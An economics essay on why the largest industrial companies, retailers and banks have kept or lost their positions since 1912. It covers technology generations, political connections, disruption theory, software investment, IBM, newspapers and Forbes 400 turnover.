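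The most successful firms were Procter & Gamble, with a ratio of 8.1, and Burmah Oil, whose descendants grew by a similar multiple. Burmah's result depends on Hannah's decision to include the value of BP, which began as a Burmah subsidiary, among its descendants.

He attributes the typical decline mainly to imitation. In 1912 German chemical companies led in research-intensive products, helped by good universities and moderately paid scientists. DuPont, which then specialised in explosives, was already starting to copy the German approach. American and British authorities later seized German patents, and within about 25 years the leading chemical companies of the three countries had become much more alike. In most industries, patents expired, prospectors found new deposits and competitors learned the same methods, so unusually high profits fell towards the average.

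### American, British and German giants

The American historian Alfred Chandler argued in *Scale and Scope* (1990) that British industrialists fell behind because they invested too little in large plants and professional managers. American and German companies that made these investments gained advantages that newcomers found hard to match. If he was right, the largest British firms of 1912 should have declined more often than the others.

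| Headquarters in 1912 | Companies | In the world's top 100 in 1995 | Larger than in 1912 | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 54 | 19% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Germany | 14 | 29% | 43% | 1.2 |
| Britain | 15 | 47% | 40% | 1.9 |
| Elsewhere | 17 | 0% | 18% | 0.5 |

British companies did at least as well as their American and German rivals. Hannah suggests that they may have been hardier because Britain had free trade and they already did about a third of their business abroad, while tariffs protected their rivals. He doesn't press the point, since the British percentages come from only 15 companies. He concludes that the three countries didn't differ significantly, except that American companies were slightly more likely to disappear.

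American industry kept its lead even though the American giants lost ground. The United States still had 40 of the world's 100 largest industrial companies in 1995, but only about ten came from the 1912 list.

### A generation that outlasted its members

Hannah's method shows what happened to particular companies but not when their replacements began. Ma and colleagues used company websites, regulatory filings and business histories to trace the origins of the companies on lists of the largest American industrial companies for 1917, 1955 and 2018. The median company was 30 years old in 1917, 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018.

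The median age of the largest firms rose by 68 years, about two-thirds of the 101-year rise that would have occurred if the same companies had stayed on top throughout. If new generations of firms had replaced old ones at a steady pace, the median age would have stayed at about 30.

It rose because so many leading companies on all three lists were founded between 1880 and 1920. Ma and colleagues call these companies a special generation, meaning a group founded in the same few decades that stays over-represented among the largest firms for a century. Identifying one takes more than a single list, because founding dates tend to cluster on any list. Large companies are usually middle-aged, since very young ones have had little time to grow and many very old ones have failed. With steady turnover, the cluster moves forward in time from one list to the next, but among manufacturers and mining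 companies it stayed in the same decades.

Belonging to this generation protected an individual leader only a little. The table compares the 388 largest industrial companies of 1955 with the 388 on the 2018 list.

| Period of origin | On the 1955 list | Of these, still on the 2018 list | All on the 2018 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880–1919 | 209 | 50 | 137 |
| All periods | 388 | 81 | 388 |

About 24 per cent of the special generation's leaders kept their places, compared with about 18 per cent of the rest and 21 per cent overall.

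The generation of companies from around 1900 remained prominent in 2018 mainly because some of its members grew large after 1955. Most of its 1955 leaders were no longer prominent. Of its 137 members on the 2018 list, 87 were not among the leaders in 1955, including Clorox, Harley-Davidson and Xerox. Eight of the ten largest food companies of 1955, among them the meatpackers Swift and Armour, no longer existed as independent companies in 2018. The new top ten included PepsiCo (dating from 1898), Archer Daniels Midland (1902) and Kellogg (1906).

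The special generation's share of the list also fell, from more than half in 1955 to 35 per cent in 2018, when slightly more companies dated from 1940 or later. But it still contributed more companies per decade, about 34 compared with about 21 for the decades since 1940.

Some founding dates reflect a company's corporate lineage more than its current business. Nucor, the largest metals company on the 2018 list, dates from 1905, but it began as a carmaker and did not make steel until the 1960s. For mergers of equals, Ma and colleagues used the older partner's date, which also makes companies look older. Their results barely changed when they left out companies with complicated histories. They also found that 87 per cent of all the companies on the 2018 list had started in the same broad sector they were in by 2018. Nucor would pass this check despite its change of business, because carmaking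 and steelmaking both count as industrial.

### Britain, shops and services

Ma and colleagues found a pattern in Germany similar to the American one when they compared the 200 largest industrial companies of 1913 and 1953 with the largest in 2018. Companies from around 1900 stayed prominent, and the typical age of the largest companies rose. In Britain, where they used lists for 1919, 1948 and 2018, the ages of the largest companies changed little, and no generation dominated for long.

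They use the comparison to rule out two other explanations. American regulation can't explain a pattern that also appears in Germany, and wartime demand for armaments should have produced it in Britain too. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers just three countries.

Ma and colleagues think Chandler may explain the difference, since he described British companies as slow to adopt large-scale production and professional management. Hannah found that British giants survived at least as well as the others, but the two findings can both be true because Hannah followed 15 very large British companies, while Ma and colleagues examined the ages of the top 200. Seven of the British giants could stay at the very top while newer companies steadily filled most of the places below them.

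American retailers and wholesalers did not have a special generation either. Most of the largest in the 1950s were grocery chains, department stores and similar businesses founded around 1900, so a list from the 1950s would have looked much like the industrial one. By 2018 the most common founding dates were between 1960 and 1980. The median age of the 50 largest rose by only 13 years between 1956 and 2018, from 62 to 75.

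Yet individual retailers kept their positions about as often as manufacturers. Nine of the 50 largest retailers in the mid-1950s (18 per cent) were still in the top 50 in 2018, and other members of the top 50 had bought a further 14. It is harder to stay in a top 50 than in a top 388, so the two survival rates are not strictly comparable. But the sectors clearly differed in which companies replaced the leaders that dropped out. The replacement was often another old company in manufacturing, but usually a newer one in retailing.

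The evidence on service companies is inconclusive. In 1970 Fortune looked for service businesses with sales as large as those of the 500th industrial company and found only nine, including Hilton Hotels and the film company MGM. The 2018 list had 139, most commonly founded from the 1960s to the 1980s. The median age of the service companies on the list rose from 31 years in 1995 to 43 in 2018.

That increase of 12 years in 23, or about half a year per calendar year, is slower than among industrial companies but much faster than among retailers. It could be the start of a special generation of companies formed by computing, but Ma and colleagues say it will take several more decades to tell. The technology companies in this group were also founded at widely different times, from Microsoft in 1975 to Google in 1998 and Facebook in 2004.

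### A model of the special generation

To explain the industrial pattern, Ma and colleagues built a model in which a new technology favours one group of entrants, experience helps those entrants keep their lead, and luck continually changes which of them are largest. A company pays to enter the market, learns how productive it is, and then chooses between two technologies:

traditional output = *z* × *n*^0.64

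modern output = *z* × *k*^0.144 × *n*^0.64

Here *z* is productivity, *n* is labour and *k* is capital. The modern technology uses capital, which makes it easier for a productive company to grow very large. A company twice as productive as another employs about 7 times as many workers with the traditional technology and about 25 times as many with the modern one.

In the fitted model, no company adopts the modern technology before 1860. The cost of adopting it falls from the annual wages of 27,000 workers in 1860 to those of 8,000 in 1899, then stays the same. The typical company employs about nine people, so adoption is profitable only for the roughly one in a thousand new companies with exceptional productivity.

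A company's productivity has three parts:

log *z* = permanent quality + 0.003 × age + luck

The term that includes age represents learning by doing, which Ma and colleagues define broadly to include know-how, organisation and established customers. Ma told Chicago Booth, the business school where she teaches, that Standard Oil was an example. It built refineries on a much larger scale than its predecessors, and by the time challengers appeared it already had experience, customers and distribution channels.

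Learning adds 0.3 per cent a year to a company's productivity, so a company founded in 1900 would be about 20 per cent more productive than an otherwise identical one founded in 1960. With the modern technology, it would also employ more than twice as many people.

The effects of luck are shorter-lived. Shocks raise or lower a company's productivity by around 17 per cent in a typical year, and half the effect of each shock fades in about eight years. A company from 1900 can therefore have decades of bad luck, then a run of good luck, and become a leader long after its better-known contemporaries have declined.

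Entry into the industry surges while the cost of the modern technology is falling. By the time the cost stops falling, modern companies already supply much of the market at low prices, so there is less room for newcomers. As a result, an unusually large group of capable companies dates from the late nineteenth century, and relatively few enter after them.

Ma and colleagues ran simulations that changed one assumption at a time. Without learning, the generation of 1900 is still visible in 2018 but is no longer the largest group. If the cost of adoption takes a century to fall instead of 40 years, companies adopt the technology too gradually to form a concentrated generation, which may be what happened in Britain. In the main version, the concentrated generation is still visible 250 years after the technology arrives.

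### Why market growth and entry barriers fit less well

Ma and colleagues tested two other explanations by replacing the new technology in their model with either faster market growth or rising entry costs. Both versions still included learning, and they fitted each to the same facts. The 1955 median age in the table differs slightly from the earlier figure because it covers the 388 largest companies instead of all 500.

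| | Actual | Cheaper modern technology | Faster market growth | Rising entry costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median age in 1955 | 61 | 59 | 63 | 57 |
| Median age in 2018 | 98 | 100 | 96 | 101 |
| Special generation's share in 1955 | 55% | 56% | 41% | 47% |
| Special generation's share in 2018 | 35% | 38% | 27% | 31% |

All three versions produce old companies in 2018, so the great age of today's industrial leaders doesn't by itself reveal the cause.

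Market growth produces a peak in founding dates, but in the wrong decade. A fast-growing market attracts more entrants, which raises the chance that one becomes a giant. American manufacturing grew quickly until about 1970. In this version, the most common founding decade among the leaders of 2018 is therefore the 1960s, because it was the last period of high entry and its companies have had less time to fail than those founded earlier.

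Higher entry costs, for example from heavier regulation or weaker competition law, protect every company already in the market, so they give a company from 1900 no advantage over one from 1850. The fitted model removes enough of the older companies only with shocks more than twice as large as in the technology version and much higher overhead costs. These also remove almost all the leaders of 1955 by 2018, when in reality a fifth remained.

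Of the three explanations, a new technology best accounts for these results on its own, but a combination is still possible. Rising barriers after 1900 could have helped a generation of firms that technology had created. The technology version is also quite flexible, because Ma and colleagues chose 13 of its values to match 13 facts, including the four in the table. It also reproduces two patterns they did not fit directly, the full spread of company ages and the overlap between the 1955 and 2018 lists, which is stronger evidence for it.

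The model's most questionable assumption is that existing companies can never adopt the modern technology. Ma and colleagues attribute this inability to organisational rigidity rather than to the replacement effect. But some old manufacturers did modernise. The Baldwin Locomotive Works, for example, installed electric drive. Because the model rules this out, new entrants necessarily gain the whole benefit of the change.

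For retailing, Ma and colleagues fitted the basic model without the new technology and estimated a rate of learning of almost exactly zero. With no learning, the model predicts a median age of 59 for the 159 largest retailers and wholesalers, which matches the actual figure. If learning were 0.4 per cent a year, it would predict 87. "Retail is like an open book," Ma told Chicago Booth, because competitors can visit a shop and copy what works. However, the study infers the lack of learning from the ages of companies rather than observing it in shops.

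### Political connections

A different explanation is that politicians help large companies keep their places. Faccio and McConnell, in *Why Do Big Firms Stay on Top?*, identified the 20 largest companies in each of 60 countries around 1910, ranked by book equity, an accounting measure of what shareholders own. They counted a company as politically connected if a senior executive, director or large shareholder was a member of parliament or a government minister. They then checked which were still in their country's top 20 in 2018.

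Overall, 13.6 per cent were. Connected companies were substantially more likely to keep their places, after allowing for industry, government ownership and other characteristics. Innovation made surprisingly little difference over the century. Sharing directors with banks also made little difference, although the American lawyer Louis Brandeis had blamed the practice in the early twentieth century for protecting big business from competition.

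Size in 1910 also strongly predicted staying in the top 20. Hannah found that decline was especially marked among the largest of the hundred giant firms he studied, but the two results are compatible because a very large company can shrink a lot before it drops off a list, as US Steel did.

Faccio and McConnell repeated the analysis for 2000 to 2018 with better data. They found that 43.8 per cent of companies kept their places, and that politically connected companies were more than twice as likely to do so. Patents and research spending helped, but less than size or connections did. The connected companies were no more profitable or productive than their rivals, and on some measures they did worse. This counts against the idea that politicians simply associate with the best-run businesses.

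Turnover was faster from 2000 to 2018 than the average since 1910, even though a larger share of companies survived this shorter period. If every 18-year period since 1910 had had the same survival rate as 2000 to 2018, fewer than 1 per cent of the original companies would have remained, instead of 13.6 per cent.

Connections protected companies mainly in countries that restricted both foreign trade and international capital flows. Restricting only one was not enough. This is plausible, because a favoured company still faces competition from foreign-owned factories if the government keeps out only foreign goods, and from imports if it keeps out only foreign investors.

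Comparing connected and unconnected companies can't fully show that political connections help companies stay dominant, so Faccio and McConnell also studied companies that suddenly lost them. In Italy, where about a quarter of the largest companies had political connections in 1911, laws and decrees of 1943 and 1944 broke ties with the fascist regime. Companies that lost their connections became much more likely to lose their dominant positions. The timing makes this better evidence than an ordinary comparison, but companies close to the regime may have depended more on military orders and protected markets, and could have declined after the war anyway.

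The political and technological explanations conflict less than they appear to. Ma and colleagues explain why so many leading industrial companies come from the same few decades, while Faccio and McConnell explain why some leading companies keep their place and others lose it. Political protection for existing leaders cannot account for the 87 members of the special generation that were not on the 1955 list, unless it also helped smaller companies rise.

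The two studies also focus on different sectors. Faccio and McConnell cite banks and utilities as typical of sectors where protection from foreign competition helps connected companies last. Ma and colleagues exclude finance and utilities because regulation affects them heavily and consistent historical lists are harder to find.

The disagreement is about why older companies have an advantage. In the technology model, companies become more productive with age, but Ma and colleagues chose the rate of learning to match company ages and other industry-wide facts. They did not measure whether old leaders were more efficient than younger rivals. If long-established manufacturers had also gained political influence over time, some of that benefit could appear in the model as learning. The test of rising entry costs does not settle whether this happened, because it makes entry harder for every newcomer,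 whereas a political connection protects one company and may harm other incumbents.

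## Computers and the internet: which leading firms were displaced

When Intel introduced the microprocessor in 1971, the leading American companies had decades of experience, established customers and, in some cases, political connections. A group of economists argues that investors expected computing to make many of these companies obsolete, and bid down their share prices years before newcomers took any of their business. Computing created new giants and ruined some old companies, but most industries kept their leaders, and after 2000 those leaders lost their places less often than before.

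### Share prices in the 1970s

The value of the American stock market fell from 113 per cent of GDP in 1968 to 45 per cent in 1974 and stayed near that level for ten years. The usual explanation for the crash of 1973–74 is the sharp rise in oil prices. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, proposed that investors had realised that older technologies were losing momentum or would give way to computing. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, added that established companies were not ready to use computers, so investors expected new firms to introduce them.

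An example with invented numbers shows why share prices would fall so early. A company that earns 10 a year for ever is worth 100 to investors who require a 10 per cent return. If they learn that a new technology will wipe out its profits in twelve years, its value falls at once to 68, although its current earnings have not changed. The companies that will earn the later profits are still private or do not yet exist, so the stock market as a whole falls too.

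The market recovered once those companies sold shares to the public, as Microsoft did in 1986. By 1996 it was worth 132 per cent of GDP. Companies that were already listed on the major exchanges in 1968 contributed less than a fifth of the rise between 1981 and 1996, according to *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000).

Jovanovic gives several reasons to think that computing, rather than oil, caused the crash. Shares in oil-intensive industries fell no further than others, while shares in industries that used a lot of information technology fell furthest. Households also kept spending, as they would if they expected to be richer later. But his later results with Rousseau on older companies' share prices from 1971 to 1975 are evidence against this explanation. The timing also fits only loosely, since the decline that Greenwood and Jovanovic explain began in the late 1960s, before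 the microprocessor existed. There is much stronger evidence that newcomers brought most of the later gains than there is for what caused the crash.

Jovanovic also measured how quickly older companies' share of the stock market's value shrank. Companies listed before 1935 lost 2.2 per cent of their share each year until the early 1970s, and 3.4 per cent a year after 1974. At the first rate their share would halve in 31 years, and at the second in 20. Computing may therefore have sped up the decline by about half, but it did not cause a collapse.

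Large companies as a group also recovered. From 1974 to 1982, shares in small companies outperformed the S&P 500, an index of large ones, by a factor of nearly four. By 1990 the large companies had fully caught up. Jovanovic suggests that a wave of hostile takeovers in the 1980s forced managers to adapt. Part of the recovery happened simply because the large companies of later years included young ones such as Microsoft and Cisco.

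### Disk drives and the theory of disruption

The best-known account of why established companies lost out in computing is Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), which draws on the history of hard disk drive makers. Christensen compared the industry to the fruit flies that geneticists study because their generations are short. The industry went through five generations of drives in about two decades, as the disks shrank from 14 inches across to 2.5.

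The makers of 14-inch drives sold them to manufacturers of mainframes, the large computers that governments and big companies used. These customers wanted more storage, and the first 8-inch drives held too little for them. Newcomers sold the 8-inch drives for use in smaller minicomputers, while the established firms kept improving their large drives. The 8-inch drives then improved until they met mainframe buyers' needs too. Much the same happened when 5.25-inch drives arrived for desktop computers.

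Christensen called a technology disruptive if it starts out worse by the standards of the main customers, sells first in a new or cheaper market, and later takes over the main market too. In his account, a well-run company can fail because it listens to its best customers.

Another explanation is the replacement effect, in which each small drive an established maker sold might replace the sale of one of its large drives. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017) estimates how much of the delay this effect could explain. A draft of the article (Igami 2013) reports that only about half of the established makers ever moved to the next size of drive, and that those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

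Igami focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He first estimated how readily buyers would switch between the two, and then how a firm's profit depended on the number of competitors. From these estimates, he calculated the cost of introducing the new drive that best explained when firms introduced it. He could then rerun the model with one motive removed at a time.

The fear of losing existing sales explained at least 57 per cent of the gap in innovation between established firms and newcomers. Established firms could introduce the new drive much more cheaply than newcomers and had strong reasons to pre-empt them. Igami suggests that researchers have mistaken much of established firms' reluctance to innovate for organisational inertia.

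Igami's result depends on the assumption that managers correctly foresaw how the industry would develop, whereas the managers Christensen described underestimated the small drives. Igami also inferred the costs of innovating from firms' behaviour instead of taking them from company accounts, so an error in the estimated value of existing sales would make the estimated costs wrong too.

The disk drive industry may also be unusual. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had given as examples of disruption (*How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They asked roughly 80 experts, mostly academics and writers of industry histories, whether each case had four features of the theory. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists the results.

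| Feature of the theory | Cases out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

If the four features were unrelated, between four and five cases would have had all of them by chance, so seven is weak support for the theory. Digitopoly objects that the test takes the theory very literally. A new technology can ruin a company whose products never exceeded its customers' needs. For example, computer animation replaced hand animation because drawing by hand cost too much.

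The figure for floundering is more relevant to persistence. Incumbents avoided serious harm in 29 of the 77 cases, or 38 per cent, even though Christensen and Raynor had picked the cases to illustrate disruption. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later article about the study, points out that this choice favoured their theory. In some of the 29, the new technology helped the established business, and in others it served different customers. Department stores, for example, used catalogues to reach people who lived too far away to visit.

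Better management might not have saved the incumbents that floundered. The experts thought incumbents had been unable to respond in 30 cases. Postal managers, for example, had little control over prices or labour and no experience of running an email service, though Christensen and Raynor had suggested that national postal services could have offered email before AOL took the business.

The theory has also produced some poor forecasts. Christensen and Joseph Bower once warned that makers of 2.5-inch disk drives were putting themselves at risk by ignoring the new 1.8-inch drive. An executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals disagreed and was right. By 2015 manufacturers had stopped making 1.8-inch drives, while the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch sizes dominated the industry.

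### Fewer leaders lost their places after 2000

In 2023 The Economist worked out the age of every company in the Fortune 500. According to a summary by Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a technology writer and former IBM executive, only 52 of the 500 had started after 1990, which the magazine took as the beginning of the internet era. The average age of Fortune 500 companies was 90 years, up from 75 in 1990.

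Companies need time to reach that size, but earlier newcomers needed less. Half of the largest American industrial companies of 1917 were about 30 years old or younger, whereas only a tenth of those on the 2023 list were younger than about 33. The 15-year rise in average age is harder to interpret. It would have been 33 years if the same 500 companies had stayed on the list, so many did leave. But Fortune's main list excluded banks until 1995, and banks are the oldest companies on the current list, with an average age of 138. If The Economist took its 1990 figure from a list without banks, adding them accounts for some of the rise.

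A more direct measure is how often industry leaders lose their positions. *Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021) calculates the chance that one of the four largest firms by sales in an American industry would be outside the top four after four years. According to Kevin Michel's summary for SSTI, an American group that promotes regional innovation, turnover rose until 2000 and then fell sharply. Among the 100 largest companies, it returned to lows last seen in the 1970s.

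According to Bessen (2023), in *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation*, leading firms were losing their places at half the rate in 2023 that they had in 2000. Among banks, the share of leaders displaced over four years fell from 14.9 per cent in the 1990s to 10.1 per cent in the 2010s. If each rate held for twenty years and no bank regained its place, 45 per cent of the leaders would remain at the earlier rate and 59 per cent at the later one. Leading banks' positions therefore became noticeably safer, but a leading bank still had a fair chance of losing its place within a generation.

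Bessen also reports that small, productive firms found it harder to catch up. After 2000, a firm with a given level of productivity grew half as fast as an equally productive firm did in the 1980s and 1990s. Founders still started technology companies at a healthy rate, but the companies took longer to mature. The average time from a company's first funding to its acquisition rose from a little over two years in 2000 to 6.3 years in 2018.

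New technology still harmed individual companies in this period. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) used language models to compare the technologies that listed American companies described in their annual filings with other companies' recent patents. Between 1997 and 2019, companies whose technologies were more exposed to others' inventions had lower profit growth, by about 11 per cent over one year and 29 per cent over five for each standard deviation of exposure. They also lost sales, market share and employees.

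Industries with more of this exposure had wider gaps between their fastest- and slowest-growing firms but no faster growth in average productivity. These findings are compatible with those of Bessen and colleagues because the study covers listed companies of all sizes, and innovation could hurt many of them without often displacing the four largest in an industry.

### A century of rising concentration

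Concentration was rising long before 2000, so leading firms becoming safer may not explain why large firms now account for so much of the economy. Kwon and colleagues used tax statistics to calculate the share of each sector's corporate assets held by its largest 1 per cent of corporations.

| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
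| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 54% | 86% |

The share of sales going to the top 1 per cent of firms rose from 60 per cent in 1959 to 80 per cent in 2018. Manufacturing became more concentrated mostly before the 1970s, and services and shops mainly afterwards. The later rise fits the spread of computers through services and shops, but computers cannot account for the earlier rise in manufacturing.

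The tax tables do not identify individual corporations, so they do not show whether the same companies stayed on top. The top 1 per cent was also a large group, with about 4,600 corporations in 1930 and 58,000 in 2010.

In retailing, concentration rose while the leaders changed. Walmart's computer systems tracked what customers bought and adjusted its stock quickly, and Bessen says they helped it overtake Sears and Kmart in the 1990s. Concentration rises when one very efficient chain replaces several weaker leaders. Most of the leading retailers of the mid-1950s had lost their places by 2018, yet the top 1 per cent of retailers held a far larger share of the sector's assets than before.

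National concentration can rise without leaving customers fewer firms to choose from. Kwon and colleagues point out that a large company can expand into new towns or product lines and so increase competition there, while its share of the national total grows. They also found no long-run upward trend in companies' profits as a share of sales.

### Few new names but much new value

Most of the rise in stock-market value between 1981 and 1996 came from companies that had not been on the major exchanges in 1968, but few recent companies are among the largest by sales. Both can be true because a young company can rank high by market value well before it does by sales. In January 1993 Microsoft's market value passed IBM's for the first time, at roughly $27 billion each, although IBM's sales that year were more than fifteen times as large as Microsoft's.

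A count of names also gives every company the same weight. Amazon, Google and Facebook, all founded after 1990, take up three of the 500 places, however much they are worth. Microsoft and Apple owe their size to computing, but they are old companies in The Economist's count because they date from the 1970s. The count measures how many companies the internet brought onto the list, and leaves out most of those that rose with the personal computer.

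Many of the new giants also grew in businesses that had barely existed before, such as web search and social networks. When Google entered the Fortune 500, it displaced a company near the bottom of the list, and the leading oil companies and banks kept their places. Wladawsky-Berger cites The Economist's explanation that digital technology transformed retailing, entertainment and telecommunications but changed oil, electric power and construction little. Banking changed slowly enough for incumbents to copy the innovations. About two-thirds of Americans banked online by 2023, mostly with long-established banks, and fewer than 10 per cent had switched banks in the previous year.

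A list of the largest companies can therefore be stable even when a new technology creates enormous fortunes and very valuable firms. Much of the gain from computing went to newcomers in new industries, which reduced the incumbents' share of total value, but the incumbents kept the lead in their own industries.

### Acquisitions, network effects and software

Bessen and colleagues found that the timing of acquisitions does not fit a common explanation for the decline in turnover, which is that leading companies buy potential rivals while these are still small and that regulators have let them. If acquisitions had caused the decline, they should have increased after 2000. Michel reports that acquisitions by top-four firms peaked in the mid-1990s and then held fairly steady at an average of 0.6 a year for each firm. Bessen and colleagues also tested spending on lobbying and found no connection.

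An average number of acquisitions can obscure the few that matter most. Google's purchase of YouTube in 2006 and Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 would each count the same as the purchase of a minor supplier. So although the evidence makes acquisitions an unlikely cause of the economy-wide decline, they may still have protected particular companies.

Some acquisitions come after a challenger has lost. Nuance was an early leader in speech recognition, but it could not match the systems behind products such as Amazon's Alexa. According to Schweizer Monat, it retreated to niches such as health care before Microsoft bought it in 2021.

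Network effects are another possible explanation. A product has a network effect if each user makes it more useful to others, as when people join a social network because their friends already use it. A newcomer with a better product can then fail because nobody wants to move first. This helps explain Facebook's position, but Bessen's *Why Disruptive Innovation Has Declined Since 2000* (ProMarket, 2022) argues that it cannot explain the general decline in turnover or its timing. Turnover also fell in insurance and medical devices, where customers gain little from other people's choices. Network effects also do not guarantee that a leader stays ahead, since Facebook overtook MySpace, an older network.

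Bessen's explanation is that leading firms spent heavily on software for their own use. American companies outside the software industry spent $19 billion on such systems in 1985 and now spend more than $240 billion a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech*. The four largest firms in each industry have increased their spending eightfold since 2000. Banks use the systems to tailor credit offers to individual customers, and retailers use them to manage more than 100,000 products in a single shop.

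De Ridder (2019), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, explains how such spending can keep newcomers out. Software raises a firm's fixed costs but lowers the cost of each additional sale. If a system costs $1 million a year and saves $2 per order, a company with 5 million orders gains $9 million a year, while one with 200,000 orders loses $600,000. The large company can cut its prices and still make a profit, so fewer newcomers enter. Bessen and Wang (2024), in *The Intangible Divide*, found that firms invest significantly less in innovation when their rivals invest more, so the gap may also widen by itself.

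Bessen and colleagues estimate that investment in software and similar assets accounts for most of the fall in turnover, and they think the relationship is causal. But a firm with a secure lead also has more money for software and more reason to expect a return on it. Although their analysis tries to allow for this, the size of the effect is less certain than the decline in turnover. The Economist also stresses demography. The share of Americans aged 20 to 35 fell from 26 to 20 per cent between 1980 and 2020, while the rate at which people formed new businesses fell from 12 to 8 per cent. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York study attributed 60 per cent of the fall in business formation to slower population growth.

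The software explanation does account for the change of direction around 2000. Walmart's systems first helped it defeat Sears, then made Walmart itself hard to challenge once it was the leader. A technology can raise turnover while a few firms are learning to use it and lower turnover after those firms become leaders.

The advantage lasts only while rivals cannot get the technology elsewhere. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing capacity through Amazon Web Services, the first large cloud service. New companies could then use advanced systems without building their own, and Bessen cites research finding that the cloud has helped productive young firms grow. Customer data and the methods for using it have remained harder to rent.

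### IBM and the newspapers

IBM lost the lead in several generations of computing but survived each time. It had dominated the mainframe market since launching its System/360 range in 1964. When it entered the personal computer market in 1981, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and both suppliers were free to sell to its competitors. In 1986 IBM was still the world's largest maker of personal computers, but it had only 12.3 per cent of sales, according to Igami's draft. By 1996 its share had fallen to 8.6 per cent and Compaq had overtaken it.

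In 1993 IBM lost $8.1 billion. Louis Gerstner, who became chief executive that year, dropped a plan to break up the company and expanded its business of running other companies' computer systems. In 2001 services brought in about two-fifths of IBM's $86 billion revenue, and in 2005 it sold its personal computer business to the Chinese company Lenovo. IBM had time to make these changes because banks and governments had built essential programs around its mainframes, and switching would have been risky and expensive.

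Cloud computing was a greater threat to IBM, because customers who rented computing from Amazon needed less of the equipment and outsourcing that IBM sold. IBM bought the software company Red Hat for $34 billion in 2019 to strengthen its position, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google still led the market. IBM's revenue fell from $107 billion in 2011 to $63 billion in 2024, partly because it spun off much of its outsourcing business as Kyndryl in 2021. IBM ranked fourth on Fortune's industrial list in 1990 and 34th on the broader list in 2018. It counts as a survivor in a study of turnover, although Microsoft, Amazon and Google are now far larger.

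American newspapers had no comparable group of customers tied to them. Many had been the only daily paper in their city and benefited from a local network effect, because people with a car or a flat to sell advertised where buyers looked. The internet gave buyers a better place to look, and Craigslist, which began in San Francisco in 1995, let people post most advertisements free. The economists Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimated that the site saved American advertisers $5 billion between 2000 and 2007, most of which would otherwise have gone to newspapers.

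Newspapers could have offered free classified advertisements online too, but that would have destroyed a business that brought in almost $20 billion in 2000. Their revenue from classifieds fell anyway, to about $6 billion by 2009. Other advertisers moved to Google and Facebook, which could aim advertisements at particular customers. The Pew Research Center estimates that newspapers' total advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2005 to less than $10 billion in 2020.

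Newspaper owners' losses depended on when they sold. The New York Times Company paid $1.1 billion for the Boston Globe in 1993 and sold it, together with a smaller paper, for $70 million in 2013. Shareholders in Knight Ridder, one of the largest newspaper groups, did much better. They sold it in 2006 for about $4.5 billion to McClatchy, which went bankrupt in 2020.

A count of leaders within the newspaper industry would not show most of this decline, because when all the firms in an industry shrink together, its leaders can keep their rank and still lose most of their revenue. Gannett was the largest American newspaper publisher in 2005, and a company called Gannett was again the largest in 2020, after the owner of a rival chain bought the business and took its name. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that new technology disrupted newspapers as an industry even as leading firms were being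 displaced less often overall.

A few papers found another source of income. The New York Times began charging online readers in 2011 and had more than 10 million subscribers by the end of 2023, most of them digital-only. It could sell national and international news to readers anywhere, whereas local papers had far fewer potential subscribers to make up for lost advertising.

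## Personal fortunes since the 1980s

Newspapers lost most of their advertising to the internet, but an owner who sold in time could invest in the companies that were gaining that advertising. So researchers have to follow people instead of firms to learn whether rich Americans stayed rich. Most use the Forbes 400, Forbes magazine's yearly ranking of the richest people in the United States. It began in 1982, about a decade before the public started using the web.

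### Turnover on the Forbes 400

*The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) found that only 34 of the names on the 1982 list were still there in 2014. Many people dropped off because they died, as the average age on the 1982 list was already 62. Arnott and colleagues therefore grouped the original names into 297 families and looked for relatives on later lists, mainly by surname. Of these families, 69, or 23 per cent, still had a member on the list in 2014. Zheng (2021) found that about 20 per cent of the people on the 1982 list had family on the 2018 list.

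In 2014, the 69 families held 39 per cent of the list's wealth, and people whose families had not been on the first list held the other 61 per cent.

By Zheng's count, about a tenth of the names on the Forbes 400 change each year, but some people who leave come back. *The enduring importance of family wealth* (Korom, Lutter and Beckert, 2017) finds that 286 of the 1,488 people who appeared on the list between 1982 and 2013 dropped off at least twice.

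More than 90 per cent of the previous year's members kept their places on the Forbes 400 in September 2025 (Nairametrics, *Meet top 10 newest billionaires in 2025*, 2025). The fourteen people who joined for the first time had a combined $113.3 billion (GOBankingRates, *14 Billionaires Who Are New to the Forbes 400 List in 2025*, 2025), under 2 per cent of the list's total of $6.6 trillion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That is less than the average between 1982 and 2014, when newcomers displaced established families at a rate of about 3 per cent of the list's wealth a year. The AI boom brought in some newcomers, such as Edwin Chen of Surge AI, but Catenaa's *In Forbes 400 2025 US Billionaires Hit Record $6.6 Trillion* (2025) notes that it also enriched existing billionaires, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

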